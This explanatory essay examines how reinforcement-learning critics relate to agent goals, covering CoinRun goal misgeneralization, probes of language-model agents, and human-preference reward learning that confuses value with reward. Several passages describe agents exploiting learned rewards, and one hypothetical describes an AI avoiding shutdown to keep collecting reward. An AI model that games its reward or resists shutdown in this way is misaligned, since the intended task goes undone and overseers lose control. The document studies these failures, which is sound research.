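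Pober gives the example of Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting. She tries them at a dinner party to be polite and loves them. If desire depends on how her reward system responds when she eats them, she seems to have desired frog legs all along. If it depends on the reward that system predicts, her desire begins when she learns that they taste good.

The two theories also disagree about addiction. Addicts' reward systems consistently predict more reward from the drug than it delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder treat this as a faulty prediction separate from the person's desires, and so as a reason to hold addicts less responsible for what they do. On Pober's theory, the inflated prediction is part of the desire. A Q-learning agent that overestimates an action's value would then desire the outcome more strongly than the reward justifies, and even an inaccurate critic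 could show what the agent wants.

Pober's expectations, however, attach to kinds of things, such as frog legs or a drug. He describes a reward system that stores a value for each kind of object it has encountered and adds these values up to get the reward in the surroundings. A critic outputs only a total for the whole situation, so even on Pober's theory, an observer would have to change one part of the situation at a time and watch the output to learn which part the agent desires. Researchers did this in Crafter by editing out diamonds and pickaxes.

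## Do a trained agent's actions follow its critic?

Editing diamonds out of the Crafter critic's input shows what raises its output. It doesn't show whether the agent will head for diamonds, because the critic's output affects behaviour only if the agent uses it to choose actions.

Suppose we change a critic's outputs after training and leave everything else alone. In the small-prize corridor, Q at M is 8 for going on and 0 for quitting. If we change the 0 to 9, a Q-learning agent quits the next time it reaches M, because it takes the action with the highest Q. A PPO agent behaves as before, because its critic "performs no function at evaluation time" (*Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets*, 2025).

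| Method | What picks the action after training | Effect of changing only the critic's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest Q | The choice can change at once |
| Tree search, as in AlphaZero and Leela | Values averaged over the searched positions, combined with a policy network's move probabilities | The choice can change, especially after a long search |
| Soft actor-critic | The actor | None, unless training continues |
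| PPO | The actor | None, unless training continues |

The actor follows the critic more closely in soft actor-critic than in PPO. In soft actor-critic, the actor learns only by shifting towards actions with higher critic estimates, with a bonus for randomness, so its behaviour should follow the critic's ranking, including the errors. PPO's actor learns largely from rewards that the agent collected. Some agents have no critic, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes one such method, GRPO, a popular variant of PPO that instead compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt.

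### What PPO's critic does during training

In the simplest actor-critic method, the critic's output B for a state is only a baseline, subtracted from the return G. Take the hesitant agent at M, which goes on with probability q and then collects 10. Its policy keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out the learning rate, the score for going on changes by (G − B)(1 − q) if the agent went on, and by −(G − B)q if it quit. The average change is

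q(10 − B)(1 − q) + (1 − q)Bq = 10q(1 − q).

B has dropped out. With q at 0.8, the average change is 1.6 whether the critic outputs the correct 8, or 0, or 20.

Single updates do depend on B. If the critic outputs 20, each run in which the agent goes on lowers the score for going on by 2, and each run in which it quits raises that score by 16. Four updates in five then point the wrong way. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove that in simple one-step problems where one action is always best, the agent ends up choosing that action under any of three baselines: none, one value shared by all environments, or the exact value for each environment. But the course of learning differs sharply between baselines, and real training stops after a limited number of steps. When Liu and colleagues gave the critic, but not the actor, the identity of the current level,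 agents scored 40.8 percent higher on unseen levels across the 16 games of Procgen, whose levels are randomly generated.

The baseline argument fails when advantages are bootstrapped. A one-step advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s), and V(s′) depends on the action, so an error in V(s′) doesn't cancel and can bias the actor's updates. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes this bias as the tradeoff for the critic's lower variance. PPO usually blends short and long lookaheads, so its critic has some influence on the direction of the actor's updates, but less than in soft actor-critic.

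The critic may also give the actor little useful information. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained a PPO agent to act as a broker in a simulated market where equations give the best action in every state. When clients' orders arrived at random, the agent's actions were still far from the best ones after four million steps, and comparisons with simulated returns showed that its critic didn't reliably rank nearby actions. Networks of the same shape could learn the best action when it was supplied as a label, but Wong and Campajola tested this only in a version without the random orders.

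### The coin, the wall and the passable wall

CoinRun is a Procgen game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the goal the reward was meant for. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

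To see what the critic had learned, they also averaged its output over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

Finally, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. In a typical episode, the critic's output peaked when the agent stood just left of the wall and fell once it had gone through. An agent that acted on those values would stop at the wall or come back to it. Instead, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The reward was for the coin, but the critic's output tracks the wall and the actor moves right. They conclude that the actor and the critic learned different proxies for the reward.

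### Did the critic learn a goal or make an error?

The evidence for a wrong goal is that removing the coin changes nothing. The rise in value towards the end of the level is not evidence, because a perfect critic would show the same rise. The agents trained with a γ of 0.999, so a coin that the agent is certain to reach in 300 steps is worth 7.4, while one within reach is worth 10. Obstacles still ahead lower the early values further.

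The critic's error on unfamiliar images has a pattern. No level in training ended without a coin, yet over hundreds of images the critic's output stays high at the end of the level, as though the coin were still there. So its forecast depends on the wall or on something else that marks the end. The wall could raise the output because the critic treats the wall as a source of reward, or because a wall has always meant that a coin was close. The output alone can't distinguish these explanations, since a value estimate combines reward with what is likely to happen next.

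The unfamiliar-image explanation is stronger for the passable wall. The agent had never been beyond an end wall, so nothing in training determined the critic's output there, and the drop in that output may mean little. The figure of 114 out of 114 describes the agent's actions, while the paper plots the critic's output only for a typical episode. Training a second critic on levels with passable walls would show whether the drop persists when those images are familiar.

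An actor that walks through the wall may still be working properly. PPO never trains the actor to seek out high-value states as such, and the actor and critic need different information. In CoinRun, the actor does well by pressing right almost everywhere and watching for nearby hazards, so it can ignore the wall. The critic has to estimate how far away the end is, and the wall is the best sign of that. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) also reports that, in simulated tasks with cubes, features trained to predict value were not the best ones for choosing actions, even where the value estimates were reliable.

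Even with these reservations, the experiment shows that an agent's destination can't be reliably inferred from its critic's peak. Anyone making that inference would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, which it never did.

### Coins as good news

An earlier analysis seems to point the other way. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a PPO agent on the original version of CoinRun, which differs slightly from Procgen's. One network produced both the value and the action probabilities. To see which objects raised or lowered the value, they used attribution, which divides an output among the features that contributed to it. Coins mostly raised the value, while enemies and buzzsaws mostly lowered it. A reader of the attribution pictures could easily conclude that the agent was pursuing coins.

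Hilton and colleagues themselves explain why that doesn't follow. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so training determines only their combined effect on the value. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both are equally accurate on the training levels, and their predictions differ only when someone separates the coin from the wall. The attribution maps that Langosco and colleagues made for their own critic highlight the end wall at least as much as the coin, though the researchers allow that the coin may matter somewhat.

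Hilton and colleagues describe two errors in such a network's value estimate that did not change the agent's behaviour. At one point the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin. At another it fell from 94 to 85 percent because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. They think the agent's behaviour did not change because the errors were so brief.

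They then edited the network's weights to remove a buzzsaw-detecting feature they had found by studying the value output. Failures from hitting buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent of levels, and other failures hardly changed. Removing the feature for enemies moving left raised failures caused by those enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 percent. The policy and the value evidently use some of the same features. But the network's last layer has one number for the value and nine for the actions, so changing only the weights that lead to the value would change no action. An observer can therefore use a critic to help find what the network detects, but not to learn what the agent will do about it.

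### Reading goals from choices instead

Later studies of CoinRun did not test the finding about the critic. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with V-MPO, another actor-critic method, using ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes. Agents trained with the coin at the end ran past a coin placed mid-level, and scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so they were hitting it by accident. Training with coins spread over the last 20 percent of the level was enough to make them collect coins anywhere. The results support the finding about the actor. Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour alone. An agent has a goal in a given setting if its behaviour there amounts to doing the task well. By that definition, we can't determine an agent's goal from its critic's output.

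In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that the coin had little influence on their standard agent, which got it in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels, against 55.50 percent for a program that just kept moving right. They attribute the difference to the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. Their proprietary method used 50 test levels, without any reward information, to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person chose the coin reward, and after 100,000 more training steps the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. An agent trained on the average of the two candidates got it in 65.42 percent.

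Both candidates fit every reward in the original training levels. A critic trained on those levels learns from the same ambiguous evidence, so studying its outputs on them could not have replaced the person's choice.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 PPO agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most agents then trained on a second object. Afterwards, Brown and Young placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and counted how often it reached each one first. They fitted a single score per object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of pairs held out from the fitting. Each agent's choices therefore nearly followed a ranking of the objects, although training had never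 required it to choose between rewarded objects.

Shape affected the agent's preferences more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage often lasted through the second, even for features that the second object lacked. The rewards in the second stage came only from the second object, so the critic's training targets there contained no information about the older preference, but an observer could see that preference by offering the agent a choice.

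### When value and behaviour agree

The Crafter agent's actions do seem to match its critic. Naderi and colleagues found that 69 percent of 10,000 episodes ended with the agent walking into lava. Losing a point of health carries a penalty of 0.1, while lava ends the game with no penalty. In about 72 percent of the lava deaths, the critic's output was negative just before the agent stepped in, and in 99 percent the agent was low on food, water or energy.

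PPO's training rule explains the match without assuming that the agent consults its critic when it acts. A step into lava gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode, so its one-step advantage is 0 − V(s). If V(s) is −0.2, the advantage is +0.2 and the step becomes more probable. Where V(s) is positive, the same rule makes the step less probable, so the other 28 percent or so may include accidents, random actions and errors in the critic. If an agent always stepped into the lava from some state, that state's true value would be exactly 0, and a small error would decide whether the critic's output was negative.

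The value alone would not have revealed the habit, since a negative output means the agent can expect to lose reward, not that it will end the game. Naderi and colleagues saw the lava deaths in the episodes. When they trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it did not have this habit and collected diamonds more often. Both agents came from a single random seed.

### Value information in language-model agents

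Agents built on language models usually run without a critic, but researchers can try to read values from their internal activations. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this for three models in two tasks, crossing a small grid with hidden obstacles and shopping on a simulated website. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations, to rank the available actions. They based the correct ranking on the shortest known route to the goal in the grid, and on letting the model continue 40 times after each action in the shop.

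The probe ranked the best action first but the model chose a worse one in 34 to 58 percent of the grid states, depending on the model, and in 40 to 44 percent of the shop states. The reverse, where the model chose well but the probe ranked the actions wrongly, happened in at most 1.8 percent of grid states and in 8 to 13 percent of shop states.

A probe isn't a critic, and its success doesn't prove that the model ranks actions. The activations also contain the known map, so a probe trained on correct answers might use the map to compute a ranking that the model never computes. Luo and colleagues answer that the probe was right even where the straight-line distance to the goal is misleading. This shows that the probe does more than measure distance, but it could still be computing the ranking itself.

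They therefore also changed the activations. Pushing them in the probe's direction for higher value, which best predicts value, had a limited and inconsistent effect on the model's choices. A different change, learned from how activations differ between better and worse actions, moved the choices more reliably and raised one model's average shopping score from 0.358 to 0.452.

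## What goes wrong when value is mistaken for reward?

If a training program uses a value estimate as the reward, the agent's behaviour changes, which doesn't happen when an observer merely misreads the estimate. A value already includes expected future reward, so an agent that adds up values over time gets credit for the same future reward at every step.

Designers mistake value for reward when they reward a subgoal. Programs that learn a reward function from human judgements can make the same mistake without anyone intending it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) distinguishes terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want only because they lead to something else. It shows that even slightly confusing the two can produce the worst possible behaviour.

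### A small dose of value

A proxy reward is a function that stands in for the reward function r that the designer really means. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value if it equals

(1 − β) r + βV,

apart from a positive scaling factor and an added constant, which change no choice between policies here. The number β, above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. At 1, the proxy is the value function itself. The task never ends and has no discounting, so the measure of a policy is its average reward per step. V is the value under the best policy, and it adds up how far future rewards lie above or below that policy's average.

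Their example has three states. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental goal and a large value M in the terminal goal. The agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state succeeds with a small probability ε, and otherwise the agent remains there. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent returns to the common state.

Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two, so a round trip takes 102 steps and yields a total reward of 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of M/20 = 5 at the instrumental goal instead of −1 and is correct everywhere else.

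| What the agent does | True average reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

Staying at the instrumental goal is now optimal under the proxy, although its true average of −1 is the lowest any policy can have. The reward at the terminal goal is 20 times the proxy reward at the instrumental goal, but the agent can collect it only once in 102 steps. Any proxy reward above 0.99 at the instrumental goal would have the same effect. A proxy of M/20 would do no harm if the average wait in the common state were shorter than 19 steps, because the agent would then do better to keep returning to the terminal goal.

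The mixture formula gives the same result. With V set to 0 in the common state, its value is 97.06 at the instrumental goal and 99.03 at the terminal goal, which are close because the goals are only one step apart. With β = 0.05, the proxy reward is 3.90 at the instrumental goal and 99.95 at the terminal goal, so staying averages 3.90 and moving averages 1.02. The best policy under the proxy switches at a β of just over 0.02, roughly ε + 1/M. With a prize ten times as large and a wait ten times as long, it would switch at about 0.002.

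Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the best policy under the proxy earns −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², which are much stricter conditions than the example needs. For β = 0.05, M must exceed 3,600.

### How comparisons turn value into reward

Many goals are hard to write down as a reward function, so developers often learn one from human choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, popularised the standard method. A person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network assigns a reward to every step, and training adjusts it to fit the rule

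probability of choosing clip A = σ(total reward in A − total reward in B),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the chess engine's formula. This rule assumes that only the reward inside the clips counts.

Suppose a person compares two clips from the corridor, one in which the agent walks from S to M and one in which it waits at S. Neither clip contains any reward, but a person who wants the agent to get the prize will usually choose the walk. The rule can explain that choice only by giving M a reward of its own.

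Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model such a person as adding the value of the clip's last state to the reward inside the clip. The later paper works out what the standard method learns from people who choose this way. Take two clips of a single transition that both start in s₀, one ending in s and the other in s′. The person compares r(s₀) + V(s) with r(s₀) + V(s′). The standard method compares r̂(s₀) + r̂(s) with r̂(s₀) + r̂(s′), where r̂ is the learned reward. The starting state cancels in both comparisons, so the method fits the choices exactly when

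r̂(s) − r̂(s′) = V(s) − V(s′).

If a chain of such comparisons connects all states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant, and the degree of conflation is 1.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, choices that follow the σ rule, rewards that depend only on the state, and a learned function that can output any number for each state. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value.

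In the three-state example, moving from the instrumental goal has a value of 99.03 and staying there has a value of 97.06, so a person comparing the two chooses moving 88 percent of the time. The learned rewards of the two states differ by 1.97, whereas the true rewards differ by 101. An agent trained on the learned reward receives 97.06 of it per step for staying and only 1.92 for always moving. It therefore stays and ends up with the worst true average, even though the person's choices were sensible. At ε = 0.01, this happens for any M above about 1.01.

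### Learned rewards in Atari and robot tasks

Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons did slightly better on simulated robots than agents trained on the true reward. They suggested that the learned reward was shaped, because the method gives positive reward to whatever behaviour usually comes before high reward.

This is weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems, because a program made those 1,400 comparisons by adding up the true reward in each clip, without anticipating any later reward. A likelier cause is that each comparison covers a whole clip without showing which step earned the reward, so the network can spread credit over earlier steps. The human judgements in the same study are closer to what the theorem describes. In the racing game Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent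 trained on their judgements outperformed one trained on the game's own score.

Human shaping worked less well in a follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The researchers told annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip of about 1.7 seconds. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators still cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game doesn't, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. This led to what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour.

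The best-known example of the problem also comes from Montezuma's Revenge. An agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but one trained on a learned reward stays on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues, in the 2026 version of their paper, note that the learned reward is high as the agent climbs, and treat the case as a conflation of value with reward. *Reward Learning*, Van Roy's 2025 lecture notes, presents the same case as the result of human choices.

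The original experiment has another possible explanation. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward network from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it, and that agent got stuck. They had several runs to choose from only where a program supplied the comparisons, so the frozen network probably contained no human anticipation. They attribute such failures to imprecisely timed rewards. Both human anticipation and imprecise timing can cause an agent to be rewarded for a means, but better modelling of human choices would fix only the errors that come from people.

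In the same experiment, agents persistently exploited the learned reward only when the networks were frozen. When annotators kept comparing new clips during training, they could mark down a useless habit once it became common, which suggests that continued comparisons are a practical remedy.

### When the mistake does little harm

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation. Some states give a high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and others have a high value and a reward well below average but the agent can visit them as often as it likes. If the agent could not stay at the instrumental goal, a proxy reward of 5 there would only add to the reward from each trip to the terminal goal. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings.

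The agent's behavior also depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose the learned reward is V itself. An agent that cares only about the next state's reward moves on from the instrumental goal, because 99.03 is more than 97.06. An agent with a discount factor above about 0.02 stays there, because it can collect 97.06 repeatedly.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) reports that chatbot developers commonly treat each reply as a complete task, even in a longer conversation. The model then cannot collect the same learned reward over many turns, which may be one reason the method has worked for language models.

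Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, whose learned reward is high when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. If the system added up these scores over many sessions, it might repeat the one-minute exercise and never build up to longer ones, because a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward. Likewise, if the goal were for an AI system to shut down and each step towards shutdown earned reward, the system could earn more by staying on and repeating the steps.

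The harm also depends on which forward-looking quantity people use to judge behavior. Knox and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by its regret, the amount by which its actions fall short of the best ones. Under that assumption, the standard method learns the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in every state and negative for all others. Using this as reward preserves the best policies, as potential-based shaping does. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal would give a reward of −1.97 per step, and always moving would give 0. An agent rewarded with V can accumulate reward by remaining in a good state, but repeating an action with a negative advantage lowers its total reward.

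The protection weakens when the learned advantages contain errors. Adding the same amount to every step doesn't change a comparison between clips of equal length, so the learned advantages can all be too high and still fit the data. If the advantages around a loop of states then add up to a positive total, an undiscounted agent that uses them as reward gets the highest return by circling forever and never finishing its task. Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences in 90 small grid worlds. In 1,005 of 1,080 runs, an agent that used the learned advantage as reward did as well as one that took the action with the highest advantage. In 73 of the other 75, the sign of the best loop's total predicted which agent would do better. Including steps after the end of an episode in the comparisons, with a reward of 0, reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

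### Learning reward and value separately

Marklund and Van Roy propose changing the model of human choice. Their method learns the reward r and the value V together, and scores each clip by the reward inside it plus the value of its last state. The agent then trains on r alone. Under their assumptions, r ranks long-run outcomes as the person does, even if the person is wrong about how the world works.

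The test used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the walls were solid, and the other believed the robot could leave on one side and reappear on the opposite side. The two made different choices between three-step clips, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range took about 15,000 comparisons. Larger values slowed learning considerably. Comparing only clips that end in the same state sped it up, because V then cancels. The model also covers people who count only the reward inside a clip, since V can be 0 everywhere. It fails if people judge by regret and have false beliefs about the world. The test included no real people.

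Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by how they expect it to continue. They object that automatic labels also depend on what comes next when they score a step by how often the model reaches the right answer from there. Such a score is a value, and adding these scores up as rewards would favour solutions with many promising steps over short ones that finish. Their method, RePO, treats each preference as a judgement about regret, measured against the best policy and taking into account the policy that produced the text. They report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and human preference data. These gains show that the method is useful, but they are only indirect evidence that people judge by regret.

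When a person takes over from a robot, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) turns the timing of the takeover and the corrected movement into comparisons, then fits a value function to them instead of a reward function. Getting a reward function from that value function would still require inverting the Bellman equation.
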